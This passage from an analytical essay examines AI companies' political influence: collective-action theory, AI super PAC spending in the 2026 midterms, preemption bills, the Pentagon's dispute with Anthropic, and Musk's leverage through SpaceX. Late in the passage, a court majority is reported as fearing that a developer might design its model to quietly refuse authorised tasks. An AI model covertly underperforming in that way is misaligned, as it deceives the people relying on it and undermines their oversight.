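If the speed-up never comes and the developers stay close together, their political influence may depend more on how many of them there are than on whether they compete. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a favourable law is a shared good for an industry, because every firm benefits whether or not it helped to pay for the campaign. Each firm is therefore tempted to let the others pay, though much less so when there are few firms. Competing companies might still have less influence than a monopolist, since they earn less and have reasons to oppose one another.

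Suppose a law is worth $2 billion to an industry and the campaign for it costs $100 million. If the industry has four equal firms, each gains $500 million, so any one of them would profit from paying for the whole campaign alone. If it has a hundred equal firms, each gains $20 million, so none would. The hundred firms could still organise, for instance through a trade association that offers members services they can't get elsewhere, but that takes effort the four firms don't need to make. When firms differ in size, the largest often pays and the small ones benefit without paying.

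Frontier AI firms compete fiercely, but there are few of them, so by Olson's reasoning they should find it easy to organise. A scenario from Goldstein and Salib illustrates this, though they introduce it for another purpose. In their scenario, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year by 2045, and competition holds their profit margins to 1%. Each would still make $100 billion a year, and Goldstein and Salib accept that such companies could be "immensely powerful" without any market power. A law that allowed them to raise their margins from 1% to 2% would be worth another $100 billion a year to each company.

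Competition affects how much a law is worth to AI companies. A tax cut for all of them might do little for their profits, since competition would make them pass the savings on to customers. A licence too expensive for newcomers, or a ban on open-weight models, would let them keep what they gained. Companies in a competitive industry thus have a particular reason to seek laws that reduce competition. Established developers may disagree over the details, and rivals have funded opposing candidates, but they share an interest in making the market harder to enter.

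The best direct evidence comes from mergers. In *Political Power and Market Power*, Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti combined records of US mergers with records of lobbying and campaign contributions from 1999 to 2017. If competing companies mostly lobby against each other, a merger should reduce their spending, because they no longer have opposing interests. If they mostly rely on each other to do the lobbying, a merger should increase it. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti found large and lasting increases in lobbying after mergers, both by the companies and by their trade associations. Some of the merged companies set up their first in-house lobbying teams. The evidence for an increase in campaign contributions was weaker.

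Companies that expect to need more political help may merge for that reason, so a second method used companies' uneven exposure to wider waves of mergers, which is less likely to reflect any one company's political plans. It gave a similar result. The study measures what companies spend on influence rather than what they get for it, which is harder to observe. It also covers full mergers, while AI companies have more often bought stakes in one another or hired each other's staff. Still, it gives a political reason for competition policy even when prices are low. If two of the three leading developers merged, AI might stay very cheap for customers, but the new company would probably lobby more than the two had separately.

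## AI money in the 2026 US midterm elections

The congressional elections of November 3, 2026 were the first in which AI companies and their investors ran large campaign organisations to shape AI policy. Two groups of owners also spent against each other, so the elections give some evidence on whether business rivalry limits political influence. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that committees concerned with AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, a figure taken from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. This is small compared with the owners' means, since OpenAI's revenue in March 2026 was about $68 million a day.

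### Who paid and what they wanted

Leading the Future, the larger of the two networks, opened in August 2025 and supports light regulation under a single set of national rules. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) traces $125 million of its funding to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's founders, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Leading the Future passes most of what it spends to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic contests and American Mission for Republican ones. According to Tech Influence Watch's *Networks* page, the organisers modelled this structure on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, which shares a strategist with Leading the Future. Andreessen Horowitz has given heavily to both networks (Duong, 2026, *Big Tech and Crypto Money Is Flooding the Midterm Elections*).

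Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It also has a super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Much of its money comes through a nonprofit, Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors. The nonprofit said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its gifts, which reached $40 million by the election. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous tracker of the filings, attributes another $30 million to undisclosed donors.

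Public First Action may use Anthropic's money to educate the public about AI policy but not to support candidates, so the $40 million should not be counted as campaign spending. The restriction may still have less effect than it seems to, because the gift can free up other donors' money for elections. Suppose a nonprofit has $20 million from other donors and plans to spend half on education and half on elections. If a company gives it $10 million for education only, the nonprofit can move its own education money to elections and spend $20 million there instead of $10 million. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened, because they don't know what Public First Action would have spent on education without Anthropic's money. Filings show that it gave its three super PACs $24.3 million.

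Education and campaigning are also hard to tell apart. Leading the Future endorsed 16 Republican state legislators in May and supported them through its nonprofit, Build American AI, with what it called paid awareness campaigns. Public First endorsed Marsha Blackburn for governor of Tennessee and ran a six-figure issue advertisement. Such an advertisement can praise a politician without asking anyone to vote, and the nonprofits did not have to report it as election spending.

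Meta aimed its own committees at state governments. *The AI Industry's Bid* lists four, including one with $45 million and another, for California, with $20 million, but they had spent only $1.9 million between them by late June. The $79 million for congressional seats excludes these sums, Elon Musk's gifts of more than $445 million to Republican causes, and the money spent on Proposition 40, California's proposed tax on billionaires. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts total giving by AI companies and their leading figures to industry-affiliated groups at over $180 million. Most of the difference between that figure and the $79 million is money for nonprofits or money held in reserve.

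The two networks disagree less about regulation than their advertisements against each other suggest. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, denied opposing state laws as such and asked for a consistent national framework. Yet Build American AI urged Congress to adopt a White House plan to override state AI laws, according to Common Dreams. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who co-leads Public First, has fought such plans, but he told CNBC that overriding state laws would be natural if Congress passed comprehensive rules of its own. Much of the dispute is therefore about how strict a federal law must be before it replaces state laws.

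### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which sets safety and reporting duties for developers of frontier models. Before signing it in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. Leading the Future supports the weakened version, but it promised to keep Bores, who had pushed for the stronger one, out of Congress when he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan.

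By the end of May, Leading the Future had spent about $4.0 million against Bores, and Public First had spent about $3.0 million for him. Public First then spent nearly $8 million more in under four weeks. *The AI Industry's Bid* counted $10.8 million spent for Bores and $8.1 million against him by the day before the vote. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for the Intercept, puts the two networks' final total at $21.3 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gets a higher total of $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him by including smaller committees that favoured regulation.

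Bores came a close second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and told supporters on election night that he would not take his cues from either AI company. He also supports a moratorium on data centres, which Bores doesn't. Leading the Future's $8 million may not have decided the result, since observers expected Lasher to win and he had $10 million of support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. If it did, it replaced one supporter of regulation with another who may be worse for the industry.

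Carson called the race "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it showed how much money supporters of AI safety could raise. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, replied that only losers need to spin. Politico reported in *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* that Leading the Future did not celebrate, and that a person familiar with its strategy said it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI as a strategist, wrote that one could reasonably argue the network should have backed Bores.

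Competition between owners was a check here in the sense that a legislator attacked by one group received more than twice as much help from another. But the help came mainly from a network with ties to Anthropic, which the RAISE Act regulates. Legislators who expect such help have less to fear from Andreessen Horowitz, but the prospect of it also encourages them to stay on good terms with Anthropic's allies.

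### The results in November

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries by Sledge's count, nearly two-thirds of the $79 million that all AI committees eventually spent. They became far more cautious after New York. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still held $34 million in cash, while Public First had spent $1.1 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which cites Sledge's analysis. By then, only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future ended up spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left.

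The most widely reported results cover crypto and AI together. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White 2026) reported the morning after the vote that the side backed by these industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called so far. Their committees had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side, but $64 million of the losing money was spent by crypto to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. Crypto spent $170 million of the $250 million total, so AI spent about $80 million, which agrees with Stan's figure.

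White's race-by-race list makes it possible to separate the AI money in the competitive seats. Some of it went on primaries for those seats.

| Race | AI committees' spending | Outcome in November |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | $1.0 million for Mike Rogers (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
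| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), from Public First | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), from Leading the Future | Lost |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R), mostly or wholly from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
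| Colorado, 8th district | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), from You Can Push Back, and $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First | Won |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $612,000 against Buckhout, from Guardrails Alliance | Won |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), from Public First | Won |

About $7.6 million of this money, or three-quarters, was on the losing side, and $2.5 million was on the winning side. The AI committees spent only an eighth of their total in these seats. Adding the $19 million spent for Bores brings the money on the losing side to about $27 million, or a third of everything they spent. That is a minimum, because it leaves out other lost primaries and the races still undecided when White made the list, such as Montana's 1st district. Stan's figure for South Carolina is also higher, at $4.8 million.

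Every losing candidate in the table whom AI money supported was a Republican. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, so committees on either side of the AI dispute that backed Republicans in close races would have done badly whatever voters thought of AI. AI was part of the campaign in South Carolina, though, where the winner, Annie Andrews, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

Public First described the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although its own candidate had also lost in Alabama. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future had a better record in the primaries. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates it supported had won, one had lost, and two had yet to face a vote, according to CNBC.

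### Why a win rate says little

Most of those candidates were going to win anyway. If each of the 26 whose primaries were over had a 95% chance of winning without help, Leading the Future could expect between 24 and 25 wins even if its money had no effect, and it had 25. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows the same thing more clearly for Fairshake, because it groups the results by how close the race was. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which it was a clear or likely favourite, but 10 of the 18 competitive races. A spokesman gave a newsletter only the combined rate of about 92%.

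The losses don't prove that the money was useless either. A committee may spend most on allies who are in trouble, so high spending and defeat can go together even if the money helps a little. Nobody knows how Graham would have done without the $4 million, so the effect can't be measured.

The results are also hard to treat as a vote on AI policy, because the advertisements often avoided the subject. Koltai, who examined more than 300 online video campaigns, describes two that Leading the Future's money paid for, one for a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA" and one for a "MAGA warrior" in Texas. Public First's committees also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance to voters in a Blue Rose Research poll that Rogelberg cites. Some voters may still punish candidates for taking the money. In a Data for Progress poll,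 about three-quarters of likely voters in three Midwestern states said that support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to back a candidate, though a rival super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, commissioned the poll.

A donor who wants access, rather than a different winner, may find it worthwhile to support a safe candidate. Kevin Hern, the strong favourite in Oklahoma's Republican Senate primary, received $808,000 of support from Public First's side and $221,000 from Leading the Future's. Tech Influence Watch's *Elections* page also lists contributions from AI companies and their executives to candidates' own campaigns, including $108,887 to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader. Both held safe seats, and one of them was likely to control the House.

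### Influence through fear

Kovacevich told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that a network will attack sponsors of an AI bill, and that an attack would reduce the legislator's chance of re-election by 10 percentage points. Sponsoring the bill would then reduce that chance by an expected 2 points, which might be enough to make the legislator choose another subject. If the threat always worked, the network would never have to attack anyone, and its influence would not show up in election results or spending records.

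Crypto's experience made this strategy look promising. Fairshake spent heavily in 2024, when Brown lost his seat in Ohio, and Congress then passed a law the industry had wanted on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. Brown's return in 2026 despite $64 million of opposition should make the same threat less frightening. The Bores race probably also reduced the risk of sponsoring AI bills. Leading the Future seemed less likely to attack another sponsor, and an attack would probably do less damage because Public First had shown that it would pay for a defence.

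State legislators provide some direct evidence. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Fiefia criticised AI super PACs and technology oligarchs during his state senate campaign and won in June. Carson says he has also seen more AI bills in Congress, though he has an interest in saying so. This evidence doesn't show how many legislators were too afraid to write a bill.

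### Whether the wealthy usually get their way

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page measured political influence without relying on elections. For each of 1,779 survey questions about a proposed change in federal policy, they checked whether the government made the change within four years. They used people at the 90th percentile of income to represent the affluent, and also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups. They found that the views of median-income voters had no independent effect on policy. Changes happened about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people supported them, and about 45% of the time when four in five did.

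Critics accepted the data but questioned the conclusion. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien pointed out in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way only 53% of the time. Peter Enns added that the two groups tend to favor the same policies more or less strongly together, so a government that listened only to the affluent would still give the middle much of what it wanted. Gilens and Page call this democracy by coincidence. They argue that the middle has no influence if it gets its way only because the affluent agree, since it stops getting its way when they disagree.

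That reply is reasonable, but it depends on the statistical model to separate two closely correlated sets of opinions, and the model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. The study also provides little evidence about billionaires. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012, and Marc Andreessen's views may differ from that family's as much as from anyone's. The interest groups, which include business lobbies, more closely resemble the AI networks, and they had a substantial effect.

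A less disputed result is that even proposals supported by four in five affluent Americans failed more often than they passed. Stopping a federal law is therefore much easier for owners than getting one passed. Leading the Future would gain from stopping strict federal rules, but it can get preemption only if Congress acts.

### Preemption and the bills before Congress

Attempts to override state AI laws began before either network existed. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws into a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. A later attempt to override state laws through the annual defence bill also failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order alone cannot override them. The White House sent Congress its own framework in March 2026. Demand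 Progress, which campaigns against Leading the Future, reported in *AI Money Watch Tracks Big Tech Super PAC Leading the Future's Efforts* that congressional leaders were trying again by the middle of the year. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do".

By December 2026 the main AI proposals in Congress would instead tighten regulation. Transformer, an AI policy publication, described three of them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Schiff's bill would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would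 put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others. None has become law, and only the SAFE AI Act has Republican support, from one backer.

The network that raised the most money has not obtained the law it most wanted, and it now faces a less friendly Congress. Its donors have still had more than a year without binding federal rules on frontier models, though the companies accepted voluntary commitments in the White House Accord of September 2026. Congress passes few major laws on any subject, so it would be a mistake to credit the campaign money with this delay.

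The industry's clearest gain, larger than any from a 2026 election result, was in New York, where Governor Hochul weakened the RAISE Act before signing it. Leading the Future had announced its campaign against Bores the month before. That threat may have strengthened the companies' position in talks over the bill, but Hochul also had other reasons to ask for the changes, since she wanted New York's law to resemble California's.

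### When rival companies want the same thing

The two AI networks' money can cancel out when the networks disagree, as it partly did for Bores. But both are well funded and reward allies in both parties, which gives legislators a reason to ask what AI companies think before writing a bill.

The two sides can be close on the details of policy, as a leaked draft bill shows. On October 16 Politico published the confidential draft, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The companies' outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have preempted some state laws, although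 Anthropic had given $40 million to the network defending state laws.

Anthropic's position can still differ from Leading the Future's, since a company can want federal rules stronger than today's and still prefer one regulator to fifty. Anthropic also said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. But if Congress considered only the range of views between the two networks, it would be choosing between versions of a federal law that leading developers could accept. Those choices might not include Schiff's proposal to require approval before release.

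Even when AI companies want the same thing, voters can block it at the ballot. Every leading developer needs data centres, but Stan reports that voters rejected them in 40 of the 41 local and state ballot measures in November. A Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found that 70% of Americans opposed having one built in their area. Pepper Culpepper, who co-wrote the comparison of bank rescues, argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies do best on technical questions that most voters ignore. Data centres now attract wide public attention, but the licensing of AI evaluators does not, and few people outside the industry had a chance to object to Anthropic's wording until Politico published it.

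## The US government and the AI companies it depends on

Besides giving campaign money, companies can gain influence by supplying the government. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration fell out publicly with two important suppliers, Anthropic and Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and the two disputes ended very differently. The government could replace most of what it bought from Anthropic with models from other developers, but it had no replacement for much of what it bought from SpaceX.

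### The terms Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system attacks people without a human making the decision. Anthropic could rely only on its written terms to enforce these limits. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude, and can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

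In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible. A Pentagon spokesman replied, in a statement included in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, that the department had no interest in mass surveillance, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed mainly about who would decide how the military could use Claude.

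The Pentagon had a serious argument on that point. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Thayer (2026) makes the general argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer says a company is free to criticise the government and turn down its business, but the military can't base its plans on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a product its missions depend on.

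Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. Alternatively, the Pentagon might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

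Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then forbade any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on March 3.

### How rivals weakened the refusal

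OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, so the Pentagon had a replacement for Anthropic. Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

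The value of a threat to leave depends on what the customer would lose. Let V be the value of a product to the customer, A the value of the best alternative, and S the cost of switching. If the supplier leaves, the customer loses

V − A + S.

Suppose Claude was worth $500 million to the Pentagon, a competing model was worth $450 million, and switching cost $50 million. Losing Claude would cost the Pentagon $100 million. With no alternative, it would lose the full $500 million, and Anthropic could have demanded much more.

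Rivals also made the refusal less likely to achieve its purpose. A sole supplier can keep the technology out of autonomous weapons by refusing, but with eight suppliers, all eight have to refuse. If each had an independent 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all eight would refuse is 0.8^8, or about 17%. The real figure is probably lower, because seeing Anthropic lose its contracts gives the other companies a reason to agree. Only a law, or a norm that the whole industry followed, would change this.

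The Pentagon still found it inconvenient to lose Anthropic. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on the draft contract. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model with unusual abilities in cybersecurity, and senior White House officials were soon discussing how to work with the company. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Mythos. The government could do without Claude because other models were about as good, but it was much less willing to do without Mythos, which had no equal yet. This fits the earlier point that a lead of even a few months can matter.

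Competition made it possible for the Pentagon to leave Anthropic, but the government could threaten a much larger loss because it has authority over its contractors, which a private customer doesn't have. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", because defence contractors would have to drop Claude too. Even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times the agreement's maximum annual value. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The estimate is Anthropic's own, and a court blocked the measures before anyone could test it.

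### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In the California case, it challenged the use of a law that protects military systems from sabotage by an adversary, as well as Trump's and Hegseth's orders. On March 26, Judge Lin blocked all of these measures while the case continued. The injunction stated that the Pentagon could still replace Claude (Lin, 2026). Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quotes Lin's reasoning that if the chain of command was the concern, the department "could just stop using Claude".

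Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The government had first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but dropped that argument when it could not show how. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic, and officials had tied that distrust to the company's public criticism. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech without holding a hearing or meeting the law's conditions. When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

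The appeals court in Washington, D.C., which heard the other case, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, which rests on a 2018 law about the security of federal purchasing. The judges weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against judicial interference with military purchasing during a war, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Huamani's (2026) *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform certain authorised tasks.

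That is a better argument than the one about sudden shutdowns, because Anthropic does train each new version, and testing might miss a hidden flaw. But it applies to every developer. If the Pentagon may exclude a company because its model is opaque and officials distrust its leaders, it can exclude any AI company whose leaders displease it. Anthropic made this point on October 13, when it petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case. It warned that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

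By late November the full court had not said whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. So at the start of December 2026, one designation of Anthropic had been struck down and the other was in force. The Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic remains unlawful under the Californian ruling.

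### Who gained when Anthropic lost

If the Pentagon had only moved its work to OpenAI, this would be a fairly clear case of competition limiting private power. Voters can't remove Amodei, and even many people who share his worries about surveillance would not want a chief executive to set military policy. Nobody in the lawsuits disputed the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier.

The gain, however, went to the executive branch and only indirectly to voters. Under the "all lawful uses" clause, the main limit on what the military does with AI is the law as the administration interprets it. Congress could write stricter rules for surveillance or autonomous weapons, which would make contract terms matter much less. Without such rules, Anthropic's two restrictions were among the few limits that officials could not waive by themselves. They were a poor substitute for legislation, since Anthropic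 could have dropped them at any time and had no technical means to enforce them. But when the government replaced Anthropic as a supplier, it removed those limits and put nothing in their place.

The punishment also affected people who had no part in the contract. Trade associations whose members sell to the government supported Anthropic in both courts, and told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies also supported Anthropic, arguing that the measures would discourage experts from discussing how AI might go badly wrong. Their employers gained business from Anthropic's exclusion but also lost some freedom, because each now knows it might be punished for publicly refusing the government. A government with many suppliers has less to fear from each of them, and if it can also punish one that objects, the others have a reason to keep quiet.

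### Musk and the services without a substitute

Musk's influence over the same administration began with the roughly $290 million he spent on the 2024 elections, most of it to help elect Trump. When Trump took office in January 2025, he created the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, a team to cut federal staff and spending. Government lawyers told a court that Musk was only an adviser who could not make decisions, but Trump told Congress that Musk headed DOGE.

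DOGE gave Musk influence over agencies that regulated his companies, including a role in cutting agencies that were investigating them. Few campaign donors have ever had such a role. In April 2025, Democratic staff of a Senate investigations subcommittee estimated that his companies had faced at least $2.37 billion in possible liability from federal investigations and enforcement when Trump took office. The estimate comes from Musk's political opponents and doesn't measure how much DOGE saved him.

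Musk's position inside the government depended on Trump's goodwill, and Musk left at the end of May 2025. SpaceX's position was more secure because its Dragon capsule was the only American spacecraft that NASA could routinely use to take astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's Starliner had returned without its crew in September 2024 after thruster failures, and its two test pilots came home on a Dragon six months later. NASA's other option was to buy seats from Russia. Northrop Grumman, a second supplier of cargo flights, was also launching its spacecraft on SpaceX's rockets at the time.

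The Pentagon had done more to avoid dependence. In April 2025 it assigned 28 of 54 planned military launches to SpaceX, 19 to United Launch Alliance and 7 to Blue Origin. But Blue Origin's rocket was not yet approved for such missions, and United Launch Alliance's had only just been approved. A contract with a second supplier is of little use in an immediate dispute if that supplier's rocket won't be ready for a year.

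Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, had about 7,000 satellites in orbit by then, while Amazon was only starting to launch its competing network. Ukraine's army already depended on Starlink in September 2022, when Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage to the area around occupied Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and Musk had already used one, though over an ally's operation rather than an American one.

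Trump and Musk fell out in public on June 5, 2025, after Musk attacked the president's budget bill. The table lists the main threats each made over the following month.

| Threat | What followed |
|---|---|
| Trump suggested ending the government contracts and subsidies of Musk's companies | The main contracts continued. Congress ended the tax credit for electric cars, which the House had voted to do before the quarrel |
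| Musk said that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon | Musk withdrew the threat the same day |
| Trump warned of serious consequences if Musk financed Democrats | Musk did not finance them |
| Musk promised to unseat Republicans who voted for the budget bill, and announced a new party | The party came to nothing, and Musk went back to financing Republicans |

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2025 that the administration had looked into cancelling SpaceX's contracts but decided that most were vital to the Pentagon and NASA. In the same month, Musk's AI company xAI received a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, on the same scale as Anthropic's. Trump had more success where he did not need Musk. Days before their public break, he withdrew the nomination of Jared Isaacman, an ally of Musk's, to run NASA. He nominated Isaacman again in November, after relations had improved.

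Musk couldn't use SpaceX's position freely either. He said in early June 2025 that NASA would provide about $1.1 billion of SpaceX's expected $15.5 billion in revenue for 2025. SpaceX could have survived losing that 7%, but the figure excludes revenue from the Pentagon, and the company also needs federal licences to launch rockets and use radio frequencies. US export controls make it very hard to move a rocket business abroad. Tesla, Musk's car company, lost about $150 billion of its market value on the day of the quarrel. The two sides made peace, which is unsurprising given that each could hurt the other badly and neither could leave.

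The contrast with Anthropic fits the idea that a supplier is safest when the government can't replace it. Musk kept his contracts after publicly calling for Trump's removal, while Anthropic lost its own after negotiating politely. But other differences might explain the outcome. Musk was a Republican donor who soon said he regretted some of his posts, and SpaceX had not refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for a particular purpose. Anthropic had supported AI regulation, hadn't supported Trump, and kept refusing the Pentagon. The review of SpaceX's contracts is the best evidence that dependence mattered, because officials considered cancelling them and found that the government needed them.

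In February 2026 SpaceX took over xAI, which had bought the social network X a year earlier. Musk said the purpose was to build data centres in orbit, but the merger also put a frontier developer, a large social network, Starlink and the country's main launch provider in one company under his control. This gives xAI, which operates in a competitive market, some of the protection that SpaceX gets from its near-monopoly in launch. The Pentagon could replace xAI's model, Grok, about as easily as it replaced Claude, but officials who wanted to punish xAI as they had punished Anthropic would now be punishing part of the company that flies NASA's astronauts. Musk may never need to threaten to link SpaceX's government work to the treatment of xAI, and there is no sign that he has.

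### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, by then part of SpaceX. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" and refers vaguely to future laws. The layers include internal controls, internal and outside audits, and oversight by each company's board. Trump called the pact "morally binding", which suggests that nobody could enforce it in court.

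Basu treats the Accord as self-regulation, and its terms support that view. The companies hire their own auditors, much as banks once paid the agencies that rated their securities, and an auditor who is too strict may lose the client. The Accord sets no penalty for a company that fails an audit. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented the Accord as the companies "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start". If the six signatories also write the detailed standards behind the one-page pact, they could choose standards they already meet but a newcomer would find expensive.

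Ganesh Sitaraman, who had earlier proposed regulating AI companies like utilities, argues in *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy* (2026) that concentrated private wealth threatens a democracy from within and also corrupts its dealings with other countries. He begins with a lunch at the June summit of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis sat on either side of Trump, while Amodei and the head of Salesforce sat on either side of the French president. The seating is weak evidence of who controls policy, since governments also invite people they want something from. But it does show that the G7 leaders thought they had to deal with these companies directly.

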